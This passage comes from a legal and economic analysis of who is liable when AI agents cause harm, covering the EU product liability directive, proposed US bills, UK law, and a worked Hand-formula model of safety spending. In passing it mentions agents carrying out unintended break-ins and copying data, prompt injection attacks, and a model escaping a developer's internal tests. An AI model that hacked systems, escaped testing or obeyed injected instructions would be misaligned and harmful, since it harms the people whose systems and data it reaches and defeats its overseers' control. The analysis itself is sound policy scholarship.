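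*Krone* will probably matter most for chatbots. If an agent tells the patient in example A to take two tablets instead of one, the developer can argue that this is advice, like the horseradish column. The patient can reply that the software composed the sentence itself, unlike a newspaper that prints a columnist's words, so the sentence is evidence of how the product behaves. The patient's argument seems better, because the recitals say that a manufacturer remains liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm. But the Court of Justice has not ruled on this. A patient injured by a wrong tool call, rather than by advice, can avoid the dispute.

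### Proving a defect under the directive

A product is defective under the European Union's directive if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect. This standard resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and the claimant does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design. In example A, the 4 patients per million whom the agent injures despite the confirmation step could therefore argue that the public is entitled to expect the right dose.

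The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that can still update its agent remains responsible for defects the software develops after sale. A large enough update, or enough continued learning, can count as putting a new product on the market.

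Developers keep some defenses under the directive. A court cannot find a product defective only because a better version exists, so adding a confirmation screen in June does not by itself prove that the May version was defective. A developer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, even if the company did not have it. This defense might cover a wholly new kind of failure, but it would not cover wrong orders that the developer could have counted in its own records. Member states can remove this defense in some cases.

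A prompt injection attack would not reduce what the developer owes, because the manufacturer of a defective product owes the injured person full compensation even if a third party's act contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. The patient must still show that the agent was less safe than the public may expect, but does not face the American argument that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation.

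The rules on evidence could help claimants as much as the definition of a product does. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This may include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling its data, such as a table of wrong orders by month. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective if:

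- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include a rule requiring it to keep logs; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under the recitals, which mention machine learning, a claimant need not explain an AI system's inner workings to qualify. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. Ordinarily, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A single wrong dose may not be obvious enough to count as a malfunction.

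### The three examples in Europe

The patient in example A has a good claim. The directive covers personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and the losses that follow from it. The patient can sue the company that built the assistant and, if the model was defective, the model's developer. If both are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the developer's authorized representative in the EU. A clinic that only offers the assistant is probably not a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it puts its own name on the assistant and presents itself as the maker. A contract cannot limit these companies' liability to the patient.

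The directive expressly covers the destruction of data, but the firm in example B gets nothing under it because only natural persons (human beings) can claim. They can claim only for data that they do not use for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deletes the only copies of the family photos could recover the cost of restoring them, unless they were a photographer who also used the photos for work. The same photographer could still claim for a damaged laptop used for both family and work, because the directive excludes property only when its use is exclusively professional. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

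A claim by the server's owner in example C would probably fail too. The owner is probably a company, and copying data does not destroy or corrupt it. The recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and leave privacy violations and purely financial loss to other laws. People whose personal details the agent copied may have a claim under Europe's data protection rules, but not under this directive.

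A person injured by an agent still in testing might have a stronger claim in the EU than in the United States. The directive covers products that a company has "put into service" as well as those it has placed on the market. A product is put into service when it is first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a manufacturer can be a company that develops a product for its own use. If a developer used an unreleased agent to handle the company's own business in Dublin and the agent injured someone, the victim could argue that the developer had put it into service. A developer running a safety test could answer that testing a product is not yet using it, and the recitals' examples, such as lifts and medical devices, do not settle the question.

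### Open models, dates and the abandoned AI directive

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research should therefore be exempt. If a company builds that model into a refill assistant, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. A business that releases a free model to attract paying customers has a weaker claim to the exemption, because a supply can be commercial even when nobody pays. Its license may also not meet the directive's description of open-source software, which anyone must be free to run, copy, change and share.

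The directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 law covered products marketed before that date. Read literally, neither law covered a product first sold on December 9. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the 9 to an 8. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the old date. An agent already on sale by the deadline remains under the 1985 law, although a victim could argue that a later substantial update made it a new product.

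Member states also have to write the rules into national law by December 9. EU law does not let an injured person directly enforce a directive against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, the patient would have to persuade a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, or seek compensation from the state for its delay. The court could adopt that interpretation only as far as the wording of the national law allows.

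The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. This hurts the firm in example B most, because it can't use the product rules and has to rely on its contract or on national negligence law without the proposed disclosure orders and presumption.

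### The White House and the September hearing

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new regulation. According to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), the administration's AI task force warned developers on October 9, 2026, to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

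The weakness of this position is that existing law may not make the creators liable, given the unsettled status of agents, the economic loss rule and the hacking statute's requirement of intent. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable. This is a fair description of a break-in that nobody intended and that caused only financial loss, but it goes a little too far if it includes negligence, which still applies when a careless developer causes physical harm. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also finds that existing law may offer no clear answer.

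A Senate subcommittee discussed liability for AI agents on September 30, 2026, after developers disclosed a series of break-ins by their models. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley wanted the makers to pay if an agent crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support some cases. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which suggests he did not think existing law was enough.

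### What the American bills would do

By early December 2026, the main proposals differed widely in who would pay and for what:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what harm | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Negligence, broken warranty or strict liability for a defect | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
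| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents | Knowledge of the danger for operators, missing safeguards for developers | Introduced in the Senate by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm caused by AI, including to third parties | Liability even after reasonable care | House draft, October 2026 |
| New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 | Chatbot providers | Harm from chatbots | Product liability, including strict liability | Sent to the Appropriations Committee on October 19, 2026 |

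The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Hawley introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, is the most direct in treating AI as a product. It defines every AI system as a "covered product", and its definition of AI includes software that takes actions. A victim could sue the developer for careless design, careless warnings or a broken promise about the product. The victim could also sue under strict liability for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse, a phrase that closely follows section 402A.

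The bill would also make an agent's unexpected mistakes a matter of design rather than manufacturing, because it defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. Bexis points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. The omission may make little difference in practice, because a victim whose agent ran on a corrupted file could still argue that the agent was in a defective condition.

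The bill is less clear about whether strict liability would require proof of a reasonable alternative design. It requires that proof when a claimant alleges that a product is "unreasonably dangerous" because of its design, which is the wording of the strict liability claim. But the same sentence refers to the section on negligent design. A developer would argue that the requirement covers both kinds of claim, and a patient would argue that it covers only negligence. In example A, this could decide whether the last 4 patients per million recover anything. Congress could remove the doubt by correcting the cross-reference.

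The AI LEAD Act covers many more losses than the European directive. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, and businesses can sue, so the firm in example B could claim its full $250,000 loss without showing that data is property. The firm would still have to prove a defect or carelessness. A contract capping damages at $2,400 would be unenforceable if the cap limited liability "unreasonably". The server's owner in example C could also sue for the cost of responding to the break-in, since the bill does not require a contract with the developer. A strict liability claim over an agent that escaped during testing would probably still fail, because the defect must exist when the developer sells or distributes the system.

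This breadth revives Blackmun's worry about financial losses that spread from one business to the next, because the bill limits such claims only through the ordinary requirement that the defect be a proximate cause of the harm. Europe avoids the problem by excluding businesses altogether, which is simple but does not help the firm in example B.

A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the claims against the clinic in example A if the developer was part of the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the clinic could have to pay in its place. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment over earlier injuries. Developers could fairly object that this changes the rules after the event.

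The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, does not depend on whether an agent is a product. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute in the Perplexity case. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as imposing both civil and criminal liability. A Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the separate standards:

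- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases too. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

This bill would help the server's owner in example C more than a ruling that agents are products would. The hacking statute already counts the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring systems as a loss, and under the bill the owner would no longer have to find a person who intended the break-in. The standard for developers is close to negligence, so the owner would still have to show which safeguards were missing. The firm in example B would probably gain nothing, since it had given the coding agent access to its own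 systems, and the bill is irrelevant to the patient in example A.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). How much this would help the server's owner in example C depends on whether the act covers financial loss. On the day of the draft's release, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

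New Jersey could define AI chatbots as products before Congress acts. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that an Assembly committee approved the bill two weeks after its introduction. Supporters say it follows a model bill by the privacy group EPIC and two other organizations. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would also make companies regularly tell users that a chatbot is not a person. New Jersey's product liability statute doesn't define "product". The bill would settle whether chatbots qualify, but an agent that reorders medicine without holding a conversation might not count as a chatbot.

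A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. It would also void contracts that require other companies to cover those developers' liability. It has no legal effect unless a legislature adopts it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a Senate draft that combines new claims against developers with limits on state AI rules, a trade that developers might accept.

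Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from liability when licensed professionals use their AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, a document describing the model, so that professionals can judge what they are using, according to PYMNTS. The proposal resembles the reasoning in the Alabama heart-test case, in which the doctors were responsible for interpreting the results. This protection makes sense when a physician reviews each refill, but much less sense when a refill agent works alone, because no professional is there to notice a mistake.

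### Objections to the bills

Critics say the bills would slow American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's proposals would set back the industry and the economy. Roll Call reported that Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasized competition with China at the September hearing. The European directive's drafters instead predict that clear liability rules will encourage companies and customers to adopt AI. Both predictions depend on how much developers would change what they do, so reading the bills cannot test them.

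A more specific objection is that the AI LEAD Act's definition is too broad. It includes software that uses "other algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)" to help with decisions. A tax calculator or a route planner might qualify, though neither raises the problems that led to the bill. A definition limited to systems that learn from data, or that act without a person's approval, would better serve the bill's purpose.

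Bexis also objects that the bill's findings treat unproven claims against chatbots as established. The findings do state as fact that teenagers died after a chatbot exploited them, although no court had decided those cases. But legislatures often act before a verdict, and the case for defining AI as a product does not depend on who was right in *Garcia*. The trial lawyers' association, whose members would earn fees from the lawsuits, supports the bill. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it says the bill would give AI victims the same access to a judge and jury as victims of other products.

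A statute can define a chatbot as a product, but it can't remove the free-speech objection that Goldman and FIRE raised against *Garcia*, because the courts decide whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The AI LEAD Act says it sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", yet its list of harms includes the offensive "distortion of a person's behavior", and a chatbot distorts behavior mainly through words. A court could uphold the bill for tool calls and still refuse to apply the distortion provision to a conversation. The New Jersey bill is more vulnerable to the objection because it covers chatbots and also regulates their content.

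Open-weight models would be difficult to assess under the Hawley-Murphy bill because a court would have to decide whether safeguards that users can remove are reasonable. If they are not, releasing a capable model openly could become too risky. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which the companies say strengthen cyber defenses and transparency. The bill would not ban these models, but the threat of criminal charges might affect developers in much the same way.

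Some advocates want a statutory duty of care instead of a new definition of a product. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes requiring chatbot companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. This avoids the question of whether a chatbot is a product and would give victims some of the evidence they now struggle to obtain. But a child harmed despite reasonable precautions would get no compensation, and the proposal does not cover the adults and businesses in the three examples.

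### The United Kingdom

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to carry out the EU's 1985 directive, imposes strict liability for defective products. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect. The act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components. Software inside an insulin pump is therefore part of a product, but an agent that reaches the customer over the internet is probably not a product.

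The main English authority on whether software counts as goods is a remark in *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a contract case. A fault in ICL's program led a local council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. One appeal judge said that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program itself is not. The remark did not decide the case, and it concerned sales law. A court might read the 1987 act more broadly, but the patient in example A would be wise to claim negligence as well.

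The firm's claim in example B would fail even if an agent were a product, because the act excludes damage to property not ordinarily intended for private use. Consumers who lose data may also have a claim under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which treats "digital content" as a category separate from goods and services. If a trader's digital content damages a consumer's device or other files, the consumer can claim compensation, but only if reasonable care would have prevented the damage. That is a negligence standard, and it applies only between the consumer and the trader who supplied the content.

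The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets ministers write new product safety rules, defines a product as "a tangible item that results from a method of production". The 2025 act concerns safety regulation, not compensation, so it does not prevent a court from treating software as a product under the 1987 act. Still, a developer's lawyer could cite the definition as a sign that Parliament thinks of products as physical things.

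In 2025, the Law Commission, which can recommend but not enact legal reforms for England and Wales, took on a review of the 1987 act, and the review covers software and AI. If Parliament copied the EU's definition, the patient in example A could claim under strict liability, but the firm and the server's owner would still have no claim unless Parliament also expanded the types of loss that can be recovered. Meanwhile, a British developer that sells the same agent in London and Paris will face strict liability for injuries the agent causes in France, but probably only liability for negligence for the same injuries at home.

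## How each liability rule affects spending on safety

In the standard economic model of accidents, strict liability and negligence lead a company to take the same precautions, and they differ mainly in who pays for the accidents that still happen. A developer that faces strict liability in Paris but only negligence in London would therefore not necessarily do more safety work for its French customers. But the model assumes that victims can recover all their losses and that courts can tell good safety work from bad. AI agents make both assumptions less likely to hold, and when either fails, the choice of rule can change how much a developer spends on safety.

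### The Hand formula

The usual starting point is a case about the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944 with a load of flour. Workers from a tug had adjusted the lines holding the barge. The lines gave way, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to call for help.

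To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it was likely to prevent (*United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, 1947). Under his test, a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the resulting loss (L). Hand held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

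### One agent under four rules

To apply the formula to an invented example, suppose an AI agent runs 1,000,000 tasks a year and each failure costs someone $10,000. The developer can spend nothing, $1 million or $2.5 million a year on safety work.

| Safety work per year | Failures | Harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 million | 200 | $2 million | $3 million |
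| $2.5 million | 100 | $1 million | $3.5 million |

The middle level is best for society because its total cost is lowest. Spending the first $1 million prevents 300 failures, which would have cost $3 million. Raising spending to $2.5 million costs another $1.5 million but prevents only 100 more failures, which would have cost $1 million. Under Hand's test, a developer who spends $1 million has taken reasonable care and need not spend more. Each level has to be compared with the one below it. Comparing the top level only with spending nothing would wrongly suggest that reasonable care requires it, because $2.5 million would prevent $4 million of harm.

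A developer that considers only money will choose the option that minimizes its own total cost of safety work and damages. The next table gives its yearly cost under each rule, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | No safety work | $1 million of work | $2.5 million of work | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | None |
| Negligence | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | $1 million |
| Design-defect liability | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | $1 million |
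| Full strict liability | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | $1 million |

Suppose spending $1 million on safety would reduce failures from 500 to 200. Under negligence, a developer that spends the $1 million has met the standard of care and owes nothing for the remaining 200. If it spends nothing and nobody can tell which failures were preventable, it owes damages for all 500. Care would have prevented 60 percent of them, so each victim can show that it would probably have prevented theirs. Even if a court could identify the 300 preventable failures, the developer would owe $3 million for those, which is more than the $1 million it saved.

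Design-defect liability gives the same figures under the risk-utility test, because the $1 million program is a reasonable alternative to doing nothing, but the $2.5 million program is not a reasonable alternative to the $1 million one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury might find the agent defective almost whenever it failed, which would move the figures toward those for full strict liability.

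Under full strict liability, the developer pays for every failure, whether or not the agent was defective, which is more than American product liability usually requires. The developer spends $1 million on safety and pays $2 million in damages. It has no reason to move to the top safety level, which would cost another $1.5 million and reduce damages by only $1 million.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the general result that negligence and strict liability both produce the best level of care if damages equal the harm and courts set the standard of care correctly. Under those conditions, a ruling that strict liability applies to agents would decide who bears $2 million of harm a year but would not make the agent safer.

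### When most of the harm does not count

Many failures of AI agents cause only financial loss, which the economic loss rule usually excludes. Suppose it excludes 90 percent of the harm in the example. Under full strict liability, the developer owes $500,000 if it does no safety work. If it spends $1 million on safety, it still owes $200,000, for a total of $1.2 million. The top level of safety work costs it $2.6 million in total. Doing nothing is the cheapest choice for the developer, but society then bears $5 million a year instead of the $3 million it would bear if the developer spent $1 million.

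A negligence rule doesn't give the developer a financial reason to take more care here. A developer that a court finds careless pays $500,000 in damages, half of what care would have cost, so it can treat the damages as a business expense and continue as before.

Under full strict liability, the developer adopts the $1 million safety program only if more than a third of the harm counts toward its liability. Under negligence, the threshold is a fifth, provided that the court considers all the harm when it decides what care was reasonable. If a quarter of the harm counts, for example, doing nothing costs the developer $1.25 million under either rule. Adopting the program costs $1 million under negligence, because it ends the developer's liability. Under strict liability, the total is $1.5 million, because the developer still pays for a quarter of the remaining harm. Negligence can therefore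 produce more safety work than strict liability when victims can recover only part of their losses. The same arithmetic applies if the losses are recoverable but most victims never sue or never discover which agent harmed them.

A legislature could close this gap by making financial losses recoverable, as the AI LEAD Act would. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close part of it within negligence law by recognizing a duty to take care against financial or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan's examples include a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, who would probably have no negligence claim now. If such a change raised the recoverable share from 10 percent to 40 percent, the developer in the earlier example would do the $1 million of work under either rule.

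Customers can sometimes give sellers a reason to take care when the law doesn't. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains when this happens, using the example of food poisoning at restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they will pay more to eat at a clean one, and restaurants will take proper care without any liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for cleaning its kitchen, so no restaurant has a reason to clean.

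Business customers like the firm in example B are in much the same position as the diners. If they bear the excluded 90 percent of the harm, the middle level of safety work saves them $2.70 per task and costs the developer only 70 cents. They should be glad to pay for it, but they have to recognize the safer agent. A firm that runs 1,000 tasks a year would expect a failure every two years from the worse agent and every five years from the better one, so it will not learn much from its own experience, though it might from published failure rates. The server's owner in example C never chose an agent, so information would not let them reward the careful developer.

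### How much people use the agent

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how many tasks people give to the agent. At the middle level of safety work, 200 failures a year come to $2 of expected harm per task. Suppose the victims are strangers and a particular task is worth $1.50 to the user after the cost of running the agent. Running that task leaves society 50 cents worse off on average.

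Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for the harm because it has taken reasonable care. It doesn't need to include the harm in its price, so the user runs the task. Under strict liability, the developer has to charge an extra $2 to cover damages, so the user does the task by hand or skips it. If 200,000 of the million tasks were like this one, strict liability would prevent 40 failures a year, avoiding $400,000 of harm but losing $300,000 in benefits.

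Shavell gives the example of a careful driver who goes out on a whim. Under negligence law, courts consider how carefully the driver drove but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians, so people drive too much. Similarly, if careful taxi companies don't pay for the injuries they cause to pedestrians, fares are too low and people take too many rides.

Courts could in principle ask whether an agent should have run a task at all, but they would have to know what the task was worth to the user. Strict liability leaves that judgment to users, who have this information, but it influences them through the price. If a developer charges a flat monthly fee, customers pay a little more each month, but an additional task still costs them nothing. Even a charge per task can fail to reflect the risk if it is the same for a weather query as for a medicine order.

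The effect is also smaller when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they will take the $2 into account under either rule. If the developer compensates them in full, however, they no longer have a reason to avoid risky uses. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can make both injurers and victims choose the right amount of activity. Each would have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other can't achieve that. A court or legislature therefore has to decide whose activity matters more. In example C, it is surely the agent's, because the server's owner could hardly reduce its exposure except by going offline.

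### Safety work that courts cannot judge

To apply the negligence rule correctly, a court needs most of the figures in the first table: what each level of safety work costs, how many failures it prevents, and which level the developer chose. Under full strict liability, the court needs to know only whether the agent caused the harm and how large the harm was. This is probably the strongest practical argument for strict liability, since even experts disagree about which AI safety methods work. Design-defect liability lacks this advantage because the plaintiff must prove that a better design was available.

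In the example, society loses more if the court demands too little spending on safety than if it demands too much. If the court wrongly demands the $2.5 million program, the developer will comply, because spending $1 million and paying $2 million in damages would cost it more. Society then loses $500,000 a year compared with the best outcome. If the court demands a $4 million program, the developer will ignore the standard, spend $1 million, which is the best level, and pay the damages. But if the court demands nothing, perhaps because no rival does any safety work either, the developer will do nothing, and society will lose $2 million a year. Judges who defer to the habits of a young industry could easily make that mistake. Hand himself thought custom might settle whether an attendant had to stay aboard a barge at night.

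Unpredictable courts can also lead developers to spend too little or too much on safety. A developer that does no safety work and has less than a one-in-five chance of losing in court will not start, even if it expects no liability once it takes care. A conscientious developer may instead spend too much. Shavell finds that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful a company was, the company may spend more than the best amount to give itself a margin.

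The negligence standard doesn't reach some useful safety work. Suppose that $500,000 a year of research, on top of the $1 million program, would cut failures from 200 to 100. Under full strict liability, the developer would pay for the research because it would save $1 million in damages. Under negligence, the developer already owes nothing, so the research would save it nothing. A patient could hardly prove that a careful developer would have made a particular discovery. Success might even hurt the developer, because future plaintiffs could cite a cheap new safeguard as the reasonable alternative design. The developer would gain only if it could sell the method to rivals that now need it.

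Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that making businesses pay for the accidents they cause can encourage safety innovation more than a negligence rule does, at least for some kinds of AI. The argument is convincing for research that would reduce failures soon, but less so for research that benefits every developer, because the company that funds it saves only the damages it would have paid itself.

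Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, and finds this especially disturbing because society depends on them to discover those risks. For example, a plaintiff could use an internal report that an agent sometimes orders the wrong dose to prove that the company knew of the danger. Strict liability reduces this problem because plaintiffs don't have to prove knowledge or carelessness, but the report could still help them show that the agent caused the injury or that the company deserves punitive damages.

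### Benefits to outsiders and precautions by others

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its agent does to outsiders but doesn't pay it for the benefits they receive. Suppose the task worth $1.50 to its user also gives other people $1 of benefit, for example by helping a clinic treat its next patient sooner. The task is now worth $2.50 to society, more than its $2 of expected harm, so the user ought to run it. The user will run it under negligence but not under strict liability, which still adds a $2 charge.

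Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main reasons to prefer negligence, and misuse is the clearest case. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. Strict liability without exceptions would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the model only taught programming well. The developer might respond by making the model teach everyone less effectively.

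Herbosch accepts that agents can benefit outsiders but points out that reducing the developer's liability would leave more of the harm with victims, who often cannot avoid it. Herbosch suggests that society could instead cover part of the cost through subsidies or mandatory insurance. That would keep the incentive to prevent failures while rewarding the developer for useful work. But someone would have to estimate the benefits to outsiders, and developers would have an incentive to exaggerate them. Many of an agent's benefits go to customers, and the developer can already charge for those.

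The basic model also assumes that only the developer can prevent failures. Suppose a deployer could spend $200,000 on backups and approval screens and prevent 80 of the remaining 200 failures, which cost $800,000. The deployer saves nothing by spending the money if it is the victim and the developer has to compensate it in full, or if the victims are strangers and only the developer is liable to them.

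The usual answer is to reduce a careless victim's compensation, as in the barge case. Hand applied his formula to the barge owner's own precautions, and the owner recovered less because it had left the barge unattended. If a court did the same to a careless deployer, the backups would be worth buying. The law can protect strangers by making the deployer liable for its own negligence alongside the developer. But the court must then judge whether the deployer took enough care, so strict liability loses some of its simplicity.

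Herbosch proposes that developers generally be strictly liable, while deployers would owe a duty of care that becomes more demanding the better they understand the agent. A doctor who uses a simple tool to classify scans and knows its limits would bear most of the responsibility for relying on it. The driver of a semi-autonomous car would bear less, because nobody can anticipate all the ways such a system might fail. This would encourage developers to explain their agents' weaknesses, since an informed deployer takes on more of the liability.

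### Which rule scholars prefer

Gabriel Weil is the most prominent supporter of broad strict liability for AI developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting and to keeping a tiger. The law makes people who blast or keep tigers pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful, because these activities are uncommon and very dangerous even when done carefully. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's research, lists the need to prove negligence as one of the two main failings of current law, but acknowledges that the proposed reforms are much more controversial than the account of what is wrong.

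The comparison fits the training of new models better than everyday use. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, but an agent that reorders medicine or edits a database is doing something ordinary. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to require that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. The driving example supports that view, because the harm that careful drivers cause without paying for it matters no less when more people drive.

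Weil also wants liability to play a larger role in governing AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's proposals include insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities and, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), punitive damages for risks that no one could insure. Both proposals address developers' limited ability to pay, which the basic model leaves out.

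Ramakrishnan gives the fullest defense of negligence. Besides the argument about outside benefits, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can cover a model that escapes from a company's internal tests, a model stolen because of weak security, and many free releases. Product liability may miss all of these because nobody sold anything. It also directs the jury's attention to the finished product and away from the developer's procedures, such as how it tested the model and who was allowed to use it. Ramakrishnan does not think any liability rule is enough, and calls for government or independent experts to check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

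Ramakrishnan cites the scholars Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma as suggesting a professional standard of care for AI developers, modeled on medical malpractice. Courts normally judge doctors by what competent doctors do, so under a similar standard, judges who cannot assess AI safety would not need to work out for themselves which safety methods are worth their cost. But AI development lacks the long-established practices that medicine has. If most developers in the example do no safety work, a standard based on custom will excuse them all.

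Mark Geistfeld, who leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's AI principles, has raised two objections to stricter rules. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that a developer's liability insurance would often pay for injuries that victims' health insurance already covers. Customers would pay for both through higher prices. Strict liability could therefore leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, unless the gain in safety covered the extra cost. In the example, both rules lead to the same $1 million of safety work, so the gain would have to come from fewer low-value tasks, better research or fewer mistakes by courts.

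Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, objects to treating every failure of a safety measure as a malfunction, however good the design was. Under that rule, a developer pays whenever a safeguard it chose to add fails, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax". The tax would not change the developer's choice in the example, because doing no safety work would still be a design defect and cost it $5 million. But it would deter developers from adding a safeguard where the law did not otherwise penalize them for leaving it out.

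*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell, argues that for many widely sold products the benefits of product liability may not justify the expense, because bad publicity and regulators already push the makers toward safety, many victims have insurance, and lawsuits are expensive. Older estimates in Shavell's 2005 survey suggest that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. At one dollar for every dollar received, if every victim recovered under strict liability, the $2 million in damages at the middle level would bring another $2 million in legal costs. Society's total cost would be $5 million, the same as with no safety work and no lawsuits.

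John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that Polinsky and Shavell had underestimated how much the threat of lawsuits adds to safety. They also objected to judging tort law only by its effect on accidents and costs, because tort law also lets injured people hold the company that wronged them to account. A reader who accepts that second point could favor product liability even in the basic example, where it makes the agent no safer than negligence does.

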